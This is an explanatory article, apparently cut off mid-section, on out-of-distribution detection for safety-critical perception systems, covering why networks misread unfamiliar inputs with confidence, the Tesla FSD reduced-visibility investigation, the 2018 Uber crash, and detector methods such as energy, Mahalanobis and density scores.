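# Out-of-distribution detection in safety-critical perception: how reliable it must be and how users should be warned

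## What is an out-of-distribution input, and why can a perception system misread it with confidence?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that are unlike a machine-learning model's training data while the model is in use. It matters most for perception systems, the software that turns sensor readings into statements about the world, such as that a pedestrian is ahead, that a runway is in this part of the picture, or that this X-ray shows a collapsed lung. Most of these systems now use deep neural networks. Developers collect images and label each with the right answer, rather than writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like. They then run a training procedure that adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels, and measure its accuracy on images they kept out of training.

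That measurement carries over to real use only if real use brings images like the collected ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review from the University of York, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) describe this as the closed-world assumption, which is that training, test and operating data all come from one statistical distribution. Developers can make it true in a laboratory, but not on a public road or in a hospital that has just bought a new scanner. An out-of-distribution, or unfamiliar, input is one unlike the training data, while an in-distribution, or familiar, input is of the kind the training data cover.

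### New appearances and new kinds of object

Researchers usually classify unfamiliar inputs by what has changed. Under covariate shift, the kinds of object stay the same but their appearance changes. If x is the image and y the correct label, the distribution of images, p(x), changes while the relation between image and label, p(y|x), stays fixed. The standard driving example is a network trained on daytime images and used at night. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) tested steering networks in a simulator, changing one condition at a time. Switching from day to night cut success by about 31%, and moderate rain cut it by about 7%. In medical imaging, a different scanner or surgical smoke in an endoscope's view can also cause covariate shift. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) built test sets for both in *OpenMIBOOD*. The causes are often ordinary, and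 Hodge and colleagues list failing sensors, weather worse than the designers planned for, missing data that was too dangerous or expensive to collect, and the use in Britain of an imported car designed for American roads.

In semantic shift, the input contains a new kind of object for which the model has no label. In driving, this could be a road sign that appears nowhere in the training images. In medical imaging, Gutbrod and colleagues gave scans with stroke lesions to a classifier that sorts brain scans into cognitively normal and Alzheimer's disease, neither of which describes a stroke.

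There is no clear boundary between familiar and out-of-distribution inputs. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) changed the brightness of a standard set of test photographs in steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. Nothing in that series marks the step at which the photographs become out-of-distribution. Strictly, only the training images are indisputably in-distribution, so anyone measuring how well a detector works first has to choose a boundary.

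### Three places where errors arise

Hodge and colleagues describe the problem using three nested regions. The largest contains everything the system could encounter. The second is the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions, such as roads, weather and light, that engineers designed the system for. The smallest is the part of the ODD that the trained model covers, and it has gaps.

Their example is a traffic-sign detector in a car for the European market. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the ODD, and the developers never claimed that the detector could read one. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the model may not learn it if the training data include only a few images of it. The model can also misread a sign that the training data do cover. This can happen when developers choose the training settings that give the best overall score, but the resulting model has not learned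 that particular sign. Developers can address the first case by keeping the car out of China, the second by collecting more images of rare signs, and the third by changing the training.

*Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) attributes errors on familiar inputs to networks with too little capacity for the task, training data with too little variety, and overfitting, in which the network learns accidental patterns in its training examples.

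Hodge and colleagues count the holes in the model as out-of-distribution relative to that model, while Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, call them in-distribution errors. The second term is clearer because the training data do contain such inputs. In practice, available data may also fall partly outside the ODD. When Dario and colleagues checked a public set of 12,212 synthetic runway images against the ODD they had written for a landing system, only about 64% of the images fell inside it, and they had to discard the rest before training.

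### Unfamiliar and misread

It is tempting to treat "unfamiliar" and "wrongly read" as the same thing. They overlap, but all four combinations occur.

| | Read correctly | Read wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | A runway in clear daylight, located correctly | A runway in clear daylight, located in the wrong place |
| Unfamiliar input | A runway in fog, absent from the training images, still located correctly | An apple in a chest X-ray, reported as a breast prosthesis |

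The runway cells come from the experiment by Dario and colleagues, who trained a small detector on clear-weather images. It misread about 20% of an ordinary test set. When they added the heaviest fog to the same images, the small detector still read about 71% correctly, while a simple OOD detector flagged about 95%. Most of the flagged images were therefore ones that the small detector had read correctly.

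*Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), written by the developers of a radiology model, describes a chest X-ray, made with an image generator, that contained an apple. The model treated it as a genuine radiograph, reported a left breast prosthesis, and kept reporting it with high confidence when the testers challenged the finding. The developers' system rejects inputs that it identifies as out-of-distribution, but they concede that no confidence signal can fully remove the problem when a strange object resembles a learned concept.

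The top right cell is a problem for OOD detection because even a perfect detector gives no warning there. Without a warning from another source, the system fails silently, meaning that its output is wrong and nothing indicates the error. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes one way this can happen. An image can look entirely valid and yield a confident output while the internal features that normally support that output are missing.

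How much of the error sits in that cell? Guérin and colleagues simulated a flawless OOD detector, using the known origin of every image, and counted the mistakes it would let through. They did this for 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two networks. Where the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the flawless detector missed more than 7% of the model's errors in at least half the trials, all of them on familiar images. It did worse on covariate shift. (With new kinds of object the bottom left cell of the table is empty, since the model has no correct label to give.)

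In the runway results, the model misread mildly unusual images about as often as ordinary ones. On the ordinary test set, a check of the aircraft's position and attitude together with the simple OOD detector rejected about 35% of the images. The published results imply that the model was wrong on about 21% of the rejected images and 20% of the accepted ones. That detector measured only four properties, such as brightness and colour saturation, and better ones may do better. Even so, a safety argument that treats being unusual and being misread as the same thing will be too strong.

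### Why the output can look certain

The number people read as a classifier's confidence usually comes from a function called softmax. The network's last layer produces one raw score for each label the classifier can give, with no score for "none of these", and softmax turns these scores into positive values that add up to 1. The value for label k is exp(score of k) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all labels. Raw scores of 6, 1 and 0 for car, truck and bus become roughly 0.991, 0.007 and 0.002. Raw scores of −4, −9 and −10 become exactly the same values, because only the differences between scores matter. A label can therefore lead the others by a wide margin, and get a high softmax value, when the support for all of them is weak. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease images, describes this as a zero-sum competition between the known classes, which can inflate confidence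 on unfamiliar inputs.

Training makes this worse because it rewards only features that separate the classes in the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier trained only to tell cars from trucks. If a dog happens to share some of the features that mark a truck, the classifier can return "truck" with high confidence, even if the dog looks little like a truck.

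The same effect occurs with surgical images. Gutbrod and colleagues trained a classifier to name the instruments in gallbladder operations, then gave it frames from robotic operations on pig kidneys, which used different instruments. When the classifier answered "grasper", its average confidence (softmax value) was 79% on familiar images and 94% on the unfamiliar ones.

Something similar can happen when only the source of the images changes. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) compared two chest X-ray networks across data sets and found that the network that scored better at detecting collapsed lung on data from its training source did worse on other data. When one network confidently reported a collapsed lung, the upper right lung region of the image drove its output, whether or not the lung had collapsed. A plausible explanation is that the network had learned a pattern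 in its training data rather than the signs of the disease.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, under a mild condition, if almost any input to a ReLU network is multiplied by an ever larger factor, the softmax value of one label approaches 1. ReLU units, a very common building block, pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero. A network made of them is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the space of inputs into regions and applies a linear formula in each. As the factor grows, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there the raw scores grow in proportion to the factor and the gaps between them grow too, which pushes up the softmax value of the highest-scoring label.

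It is less clear how much this explains about real cameras. Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) argues that the picture of confidence rising with distance is misleading for deep networks on complex tasks. Such networks filter their input for features relevant to the task, and an unrelated image may contain few of them, which tends to lower the softmax value. This helps explain why softmax remains a competitive baseline for OOD detection on ordinary photographs. Although the softmax value carries some information on average, a high value for a single image does not establish that the input is familiar, and as the surgical example shows, even the average can be higher for unfamiliar inputs.

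The top softmax value is also unreliable on familiar images. *ShiftGuard* (2026) reports a photograph classifier whose top softmax value averaged 0.981 while its accuracy was 92.4%.

Larger models help more with covariate shift than with new kinds of object. In the driving simulator, steering networks that used image features from large pretrained models kept their success rate above 85% when three conditions changed at once, while all the networks without such features fell below 50%. Li and colleagues tested a very large vision model pretrained on internet-scale data and found that its features for familiar and unfamiliar images still overlapped so much that any detector using them would have an error above 5%. The radiology model that reported a prosthesis is also recent, dating from 2026.

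### Noise and missing knowledge

A model can be uncertain about a blurred stop sign because the image lacks information that more training data would not restore. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. A model can also be uncertain about a clear image of a sign it has not learned because the sign was absent from its training data. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more examples of the sign would reduce it. Hodge and colleagues note that a vehicle may need to respond differently to the two.

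In principle, engineers can separate uncertainty due to noise from uncertainty due to missing knowledge by training several networks on the same task. The total uncertainty of their pooled prediction is split into the average uncertainty of the individual networks, which represents noise, and the disagreement between them, which represents missing knowledge. In *Position*, Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) tested whether unfamiliar inputs increase disagreement. They used five networks trained on photographs of ten kinds of object, then mixed in photographs of house numbers. The two parts rose and fell together, and disagreement was not systematically higher on the house numbers.

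They also identify two limits that tuning cannot remove. Disagreement cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of networks, so once it reaches that maximum, a more unusual input cannot produce a stronger signal. The networks also do not disagree when they all make the same confident mistake.

Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a thought experiment. If the car-and-truck classifier were trained on unlimited pictures of cars and trucks, its epistemic uncertainty would shrink towards zero, but a picture of a dog would still be out of distribution.

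Aldomà and colleagues therefore propose a third quantity, domain uncertainty, which concerns whether the input belongs to the training domain. They would estimate it by modelling p(x), the distribution of the inputs. Li and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because an image's probability under the training distribution does not establish whether it more likely came from another distribution. In some of their tests, a better model of the training data made a worse detector. Both papers nonetheless distinguish uncertainty about which label is right from unfamiliarity with the input.

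### False alarms and misses

A runtime monitor is a component that checks whether a model's output is usable while the model operates. An OOD detector is a runtime monitor that estimates how unfamiliar an input is. It uses one of several methods to give each input a number, called the OOD score, and raises a flag when the score passes a threshold the developers set. A flag that reaches a person is called an alert.

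A detector can raise a false alarm by flagging a familiar input, or miss an unfamiliar input by failing to flag it. The false alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that it flags, and the miss rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that it misses. Moving the threshold to lower one rate raises the other. Li and colleagues tested detectors based on softmax and similar outputs across 14 models, with the threshold set to flag 5% of familiar photographs. On average, these detectors missed more than 60% of the unfamiliar images.

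Both rates depend on whether an input is familiar, not on whether the model reads it correctly. If the runway detector's monitor flags a foggy image that the model has read correctly, the flag is not a false alarm by this definition, though a pilot who loses a correct runway position because of it may well consider it one.

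## What has gone wrong when a system did not warn that it could not see?

In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating crashes in which Tesla cars had driven into glare, fog or dust while using Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD is a driver assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and intervene when necessary. It relies on cameras alone. Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021 and then introduced what NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver.

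That makes it a runtime monitor. It is unclear from the public record whether it is also an OOD detector in the strict sense, since Tesla's training data may include plenty of fog, and fog can hide the car ahead whether or not the model was trained on it. Either way, the perception output has become unreliable, and only the monitor can reveal this to the driver, who can see fog or a low sun but not whether the cameras are still tracking the car ahead.

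### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA's investigation began with four crashes reported under a standing federal order that requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving automated driving features. In one, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury. The document that opened the investigation, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles and described the problem broadly as a failure of the system's engineering controls to react appropriately to reduced visibility.

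A month later, in *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), NHTSA noted that FSD leaves the driver to decide whether conditions are within its operational design domain, and that the drivers in these crashes may not have known this. The agency also asked whether the system gave them enough information to recognise, in real time, that they had exceeded its capability.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA closed this preliminary evaluation and upgraded it to an engineering analysis. By then it had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and had narrowed its focus from how the car behaves in fog to whether the car can detect that it cannot see. The closing summary, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), describes the alleged defect as a failure of the degradation detection system "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately".

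In the crashes that the agency reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that were impairing the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The agency also learned from Tesla's answers of more crashes in similar surroundings, where the system again missed the degraded state or alerted the driver too late to react. In each of those, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. The perception software therefore failed at the same time as the monitor that should have warned the driver that it might be failing.

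The fatal crash took place on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. That is a weak claim, because an earlier alert might not prevent a collision. Tesla does not suggest that the update would have made any difference in the other six crashes.

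In March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. A second summary from the same day, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), opened the engineering analysis. It extends NHTSA's concern to the system "both as originally deployed and later updated", raises the estimated number of vehicles to 3,203,754, and lists six more recent incidents for analysis. The news site Electrek, in *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* (2026), reports that an engineering analysis typically takes up to 18 months and is the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall.

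### Undetected, late or weak

A warning can fail at several points between fog coming into view and the driver taking over. The public summaries do not show where it failed in each crash. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July 2026, contains 24 detailed requests, many of which would help to show this. For each type of condition, Tesla has to state how long the system takes to recognise the problem once it is in view, how long it then takes to decide whether to stay engaged, how long after detection the driver gets an alert, and how long after the alert the handover happens.

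The monitor may never detect the problem. NHTSA asks Tesla which reduced-visibility conditions the system cannot recognise. For each of two versions of the monitoring software, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker", it also asks for the size of the training and test sets, the number of examples showing fog, glare or airborne dust, the threshold, and the counts of correct flags, false alarms, misses and correct non-flags. These questions imply that both versions are classifiers trained on labelled examples. If so, the monitor has the same weakness as the software it checks, and both could miss an unusual kind of glare that is absent from the monitor's training data.

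Misses may also result from a deliberate effort to reduce false alarms. In another request, NHTSA asks about every update since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the unnecessary braking they cause. It asks how Tesla achieved each reduction, whether by moving the threshold or by adding data, and how the miss rate changed. Braking for harmless haze is annoying and can endanger the traffic behind, so Tesla had a reason to want fewer false alarms. But if it only moved the threshold, the monitor will also have missed more real fog. It is not publicly known whether that happened.

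A warning can also come too late because the monitor is slow to detect the problem, or because the car delays telling the driver after the monitor has detected it. To distinguish these cases, the agency has asked Tesla for details of the individual crashes. Tesla must count the visibility alerts in each drive as visual, visual with sound, or "non-driver facing", meaning that the driver never saw them. It must also give the time between the last alert and the crash. If an internal flag came early but the driver was alerted late, the fault lies in the rules for alerting, and a better detector would not fix it.

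Part of the lateness may lie outside the monitor altogether. NHTSA asks for the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. At 65 miles per hour a car covers about 29 metres a second. If fog cut the detection range to 60 metres, to take an invented figure, the car would reach a stationary object about two seconds after first detecting it. An alert that waits until the system has trouble with a particular object will then be too late for most purposes, so the monitor has to react to the fog itself. (How much time drivers need after an alert is the subject of a later section.)

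An alert may also arrive in time but be too weak to notice. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. Removing the sound matters most for drivers who are not looking at the screen, who are also those most in need of the warning. NHTSA has asked Tesla why it made the change and what testing it did on drivers' ability to recognise that they needed to intervene. It has also asked about the size, loudness and duration of every alert, and whether the driver can swipe it away. NHTSA's documents do not give a reason for the change or show that it contributed to any of the nine crashes. It cannot have contributed to the fatal crash, which happened in 2023.

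### Tesla's position

Tesla has mainly answered that the driver is responsible. In an April 2024 briefing to NHTSA, it emphasised that the vehicle is not autonomous and that drivers must remain vigilant and in full control, according to an email the agency attached to its first information request. Tesla also tells drivers in its owner's manuals to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive at all times, as the head of NHTSA's defects office noted in an email to the company (Topka, 2025). On this view, an attentive driver would notice the fog and take over, with or without an alert.

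The agency objects that Tesla has told drivers something else in its publicity. In its 2024 email, the agency listed social media posts that Tesla had shared or endorsed, some showing drivers with their hands off the wheel. In the July 2026 request, it quoted 15 public statements, including a Tesla post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asked whether each implies more capability than the system has. These statements matter for the warnings because Tesla's argument assumes that the driver is already watching closely. A driver who believes that the car can handle a whiteout has less reason to take over when fog appears, and depends more on the alert.

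Tesla also says its cameras have improved. On an earnings call in April 2025, it described a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the degradation caused by glare. NHTSA has asked which cars have it, what tests support it, and whether it would have helped in each crash. Even if the claim is right, handling glare better would not let the cameras see through fog or dust, the other two conditions in these crashes.

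Radar can measure the distance to an object through fog that a camera cannot see through. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes private messages in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone. He argued that no such radar existed when Tesla chose to rely on cameras, and that ordinary radar added more noise than information and so made the car less safe. The site's editor, a persistent critic of Tesla on this subject, disputes the first point. NHTSA has requested everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what the company understood about the limits of a camera-only system. The document's contents are not public, but Electrek guesses from the title that it shows radar detecting what cameras miss.

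Much of Tesla's technical case is not public either. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) argues that its marked answers would show competitors how FSD works in reduced visibility and how Tesla investigates incidents, and that "nefarious actors" could use them to smear the brand. It asks for the answers to be kept confidential permanently. For one later set of answers, NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) confirms that no public version exists. Companies often make such requests, and the technical detail may well have commercial value, but the confidentiality means that nobody outside Tesla and the agency can check the reasoning behind the estimate of three crashes in nine.

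Tesla's answers to the July requests were originally due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including those on the individual crashes, the list of alerts, the reduction of false detections and "Radar Saves Us". The answers on detection times, error counts and the change from red to yellow were still due in August. As of the memo's date, 6 August, the investigation was still open and had not led to a recall.

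### The Uber crash of 2018

An older crash involved a different kind of failure. The sensors worked, but the software could not settle on what they had detected. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a car running Uber's experimental self-driving system, with a safety operator behind the wheel, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the final seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

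| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected her, and the classification became "other" |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The classification became "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | It went back to "other" |
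| 1.2 | It became "bicycle" again, now in the car's path, and the system recognised an emergency |
| 0.2 | The system sounded an alert and began to slow the car |

The changing labels did more harm than a single wrong label would have done. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It therefore kept treating a woman walking steadily across the road as a newly detected object, often a stationary one. The designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

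Once the system recognised the emergency, it waited one second before acting. Uber had built in this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator had been looking at a phone for much of the drive. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked only afterwards. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

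A monitor of the kind Tesla uses would probably not have helped here, because nothing was obscuring the sensors. The useful sign was that the object's label kept changing. For more than four seconds, the system detected something it could not consistently identify, but its designers had not made that a reason to slow down or alert the operator. A monitor that checked whether successive outputs agreed could have flagged the problem several seconds earlier.

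After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay from its software, and it later gave up its self-driving unit. The old design is weak evidence about current vehicles, but Uber added the delay because it feared false alarms, and NHTSA is now asking Tesla about the same pressure.

### What nine crashes cannot show

The Tesla crashes show that a monitor on public roads can miss ordinary fog, glare or dust, or report it too late, but they don't show how often this happens. Calculating the monitor's miss rate would require knowing how often the cameras were badly impaired and how often the monitor gave no alert when they were. The investigation started from crashes, so it leaves out drives in which an alert came in time, and those in which no alert came but nothing was in the way. The list of crashes would look the same whether the monitor had failed in nine of a hundred foggy drives, which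 would be a terrible record, or in nine of ten million, which might be a very good one.

The figure of 3.2 million vehicles does not fill this gap, because it is only an estimate of the cars covered, and some of them may hardly ever use FSD. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which will help, but not for a breakdown by visibility. A crash rate over all FSD miles would therefore mostly reflect driving in clear weather. The error counts for the two versions of the monitor will come closer to a miss rate, but if they come from Tesla's test sets, they will be only as representative of real roads as those test sets are.

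The count of nine is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA has also looked at more incidents than the nine. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) concerns data on 22 reported incidents, and Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) concerns data on eight. The public documents do not show how many of these incidents involved poor visibility, or how many are covered by both requests.

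Tesla's estimate that its update might have affected three of the nine crashes is just as hard to generalise. Even if the nine were a random sample of all FSD crashes in poor visibility, which they are not, the 95% confidence interval for the share that the update might have affected would run from about 7% to 70%. We also cannot tell from these crashes whether FSD is worse in fog than a person driving without it, because the investigation has no comparison group.

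## How does a detector measure how unfamiliar an input is?

A detector can compute its OOD score from the image alone, from the network's output or internal calculations, or from a comparison with another model or sensor. Every method discards some information about the input, and most of the blind spots described below arise because the discarded information cannot affect the score.

### Measuring the image itself

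The detectors that need the least computation measure simple properties of the image without using the network. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss company Daedalean, defines several of these properties. Brightness is the average intensity of the pixels, and contrast is the standard deviation of their grey levels. Entropy measures how varied the grey levels are, usually as −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of pixels with grey level i. It is 0 for a uniformly grey image and 8 for one that uses 256 grey levels equally. Fog tends to lower both contrast and entropy, so a range check on either can detect it.

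A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers. Real images make up a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of those numbers, and nobody can describe that fraction directly. Reducing the image to a few properties, such as brightness, makes the problem manageable. Abnormal brightness shows that an image is abnormal, but normal brightness shows very little, because even a chest X-ray with an apple in it can have ordinary brightness, contrast and entropy.

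Engineers can apply the same idea to explicit operating parameters, such as altitude, position or time of day. They take the limits from the ODD and use other sensors to check that the system is within them. These checks are easy to explain to a regulator, but they cover only the conditions that somebody thought to list.

Dario and colleagues built a simple runway monitor that measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy and amount of edges. They fitted a curve to the training values of each property and flagged any image with at least one value in the extreme tails. Because the monitor tests each property separately, it can miss an odd combination of individually normal values.

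Automatic image correction can also defeat such checks. If software brightens a very dark image to a standard level, the image will pass a brightness check, even though it may contain less information than one captured at that level. Cima and colleagues warn that the correction only moves the problem to a property that nobody is tracking. They also suggest measuring parts of the image separately when the relevant objects are small, because an average over the whole image can hide a local problem.

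### Softmax and energy

The standard baseline flags an image when the classifier's top softmax value is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, where they also showed how misleading the value can be. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. They argued that the value is still useful because it tends to be lower for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones, even when both values are high.

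Softmax discards the overall level of the network's raw scores, which researchers call logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps it. For logits f₁ to f_K, one for each of K labels, the energy is

E = −log(exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + … + exp(f_K)).

The part after the minus sign is the log-sum-exp of the logits, with the full formula's temperature set to 1. An input with high energy counts as unfamiliar.

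Suppose a classifier with three labels gives image A the logits (10, 6, 6) and image B the logits (4, 0, 0). The top softmax value for A is exp(10) / (exp(10) + 2 exp(6)), which is 0.965. For B it is exp(4) / (exp(4) + 2), which is also 0.965, so no threshold on this value can separate the two images. Their energies, the negative log-sum-exp of the logits, are −10.04 and −4.04, so a threshold of −7 would flag B and accept A.

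Softmax discards the overall level of the logits. For both images, the log-sum-exp minus the largest logit is about 0.036, which is −log(0.965), so both have a top softmax value of 0.965. Liu and colleagues give a similar real pair, a photograph of a familiar kind and a picture of a house number, with softmax values of 1.0 and 0.99 but log-sum-exp values of 11.19 and 7.11.

The energy score is computed from the log-sum-exp of the logits. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that this value always lies between the largest logit and the largest logit plus log K, where K is the number of labels. With three labels, that range is only about 1.1 wide, so a detector using the largest logit alone would behave similarly.

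Liu and colleagues argue that familiar images have lower energy because training raises the logit of the correct label, which dominates the sum. This is plausible, but the standard training loss depends only on the softmax values, so it would be identical for A and B if they had the same correct label. The loss therefore doesn't directly fix the overall level of the logits, which the energy score relies on. Energy did separate familiar from unfamiliar images better than softmax on average in their tests, so the pattern is useful but not guaranteed.

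Both scores work with an already trained classifier and add almost no computation. They fail when an unfamiliar object, such as the dog that shares features with trucks, produces strong evidence for a known label.

### Distance from the training images

Before a classifier computes its logits, it converts the image into a long list of numbers called features. Detectors can compare these features with those of the training images, because the features may retain differences that no longer appear in the output.

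The Mahalanobis detector, introduced by *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), describes each label by a cluster. Developers compute the average feature vector μ_c of the training images with label c, and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how features vary around these averages. For a new image with features φ, the squared distance to label c is

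d_c = (φ − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ_c),

and the OOD score is the smallest d_c over all labels.

The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in features that vary little across familiar images. For example, if two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, a deviation of 2 adds (2/2)² = 1 to the score in the first feature and (2/0.5)² = 16 in the second.

The method assumes that the features of each label follow a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, and that all labels share the same Σ. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested these assumptions because the detector worked well with some networks and badly with others of similar accuracy. At thresholds that flagged 5% of familiar images, it missed 58% of unfamiliar images with one network and 31% with another. In the network with the 58% miss rate, feature vectors varied in length far more than a Gaussian model allows, and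 images with short vectors got low scores whether or not they were familiar.

This explains why plain black or single-colour images wrongly pass as familiar. They activate the network only weakly, which gives them short feature vectors. A camera with a covered lens could produce such an image, although a brightness check would catch it. To fix the problem, Müller and Hein divide every feature vector by its length before fitting the clusters and scoring new images. This consistently improved the detector across the 44 networks they tested. *MahaVar* (2026) continues this line of work with a score based on how much the distances vary from label to label.

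In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) store the features of every training image, scaled to length 1, and score a new image by the distance from its features to the k-th nearest stored set. This avoids the Gaussian assumption. They used k = 50 for a classifier with ten labels. A larger k makes the score less dependent on a few stray training images.

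The drawback is that storing the features of 50,000 training images takes about 100 megabytes of memory, at 512 features per image and four bytes per feature. For the same classifier, the Mahalanobis detector needs only ten averages and one matrix, or about 1 megabyte. Search time is less of a problem, since approximate search takes milliseconds even with billions of entries.

Box monitors need even less computation. Developers record the lowest and highest value of each feature within groups of training examples. Each group's ranges form a box, and the monitor flags an input whose features fall outside every box. Dario and colleagues used a box monitor on the runway network, fitting the boxes only to correct detections. They argue that any monitor using a network's features or outputs is not strictly an OOD detector, because an abnormal value may come from an unfamiliar input or from the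 network's error on a familiar one. This distinction helps in identifying causes but is absent from most of the literature.

How well a distance measures unfamiliarity depends on the network's features. Cima and colleagues show a network that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images included a helicopter type whose rotor sits on a roughly cone-shaped part. If the network represents both objects with the same features, the cone will lie close to the helicopters and no distance formula can separate them. Sun and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour distances worked poorly on the unscaled features of a standard classifier, and better when training had grouped images with the same label closely together.

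### Reconstruction and probability

Another approach is to train a separate model on familiar images without labels. One such model, an autoencoder, compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from that code. The OOD score is the difference between the original and the rebuilt image, usually the average squared difference between pixels. In medical imaging, developers often train the model only on healthy scans, expecting it to rebuild lesions badly, but *MedIAnomaly* (2024) notes that this does not always happen.

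An autoencoder can accurately reconstruct inputs far outside its training data. For example, a linear autoencoder trained on pairs of equal numbers between 0 and 1, such as (0.3, 0.3), can compress each pair to one number and restore it perfectly. It will also restore (100, 100) perfectly, because it has learned the relation between the numbers but not their range. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) finds that nonlinear autoencoders can fail in the same way and miss obvious anomalies.

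Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images. A detector can add noise to an input, let the model remove it, and measure how much the result differs from the original, treating a larger difference as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. But *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) reports that diffusion models may reconstruct unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones, or better. It therefore combines the reconstruction error with a measure of how sensitive the model's internal features are during denoising. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) describes newer methods that skip reconstruction and use the process of adding noise.

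Density models offer a seemingly more direct measure. They estimate p(x), the probability density of an image under the training distribution, and the detector flags images with low density. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained such a model on small photographs of animals and vehicles. They found that it gave pictures of house numbers a much higher density than those photographs, though they had expected a lower one.

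Density is measured here in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a higher density. New photographs of the kind the model was trained on averaged 3.46 bits, and images of house numbers averaged 2.39. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. A model trained on house numbers did not assign a higher density to the photographs.

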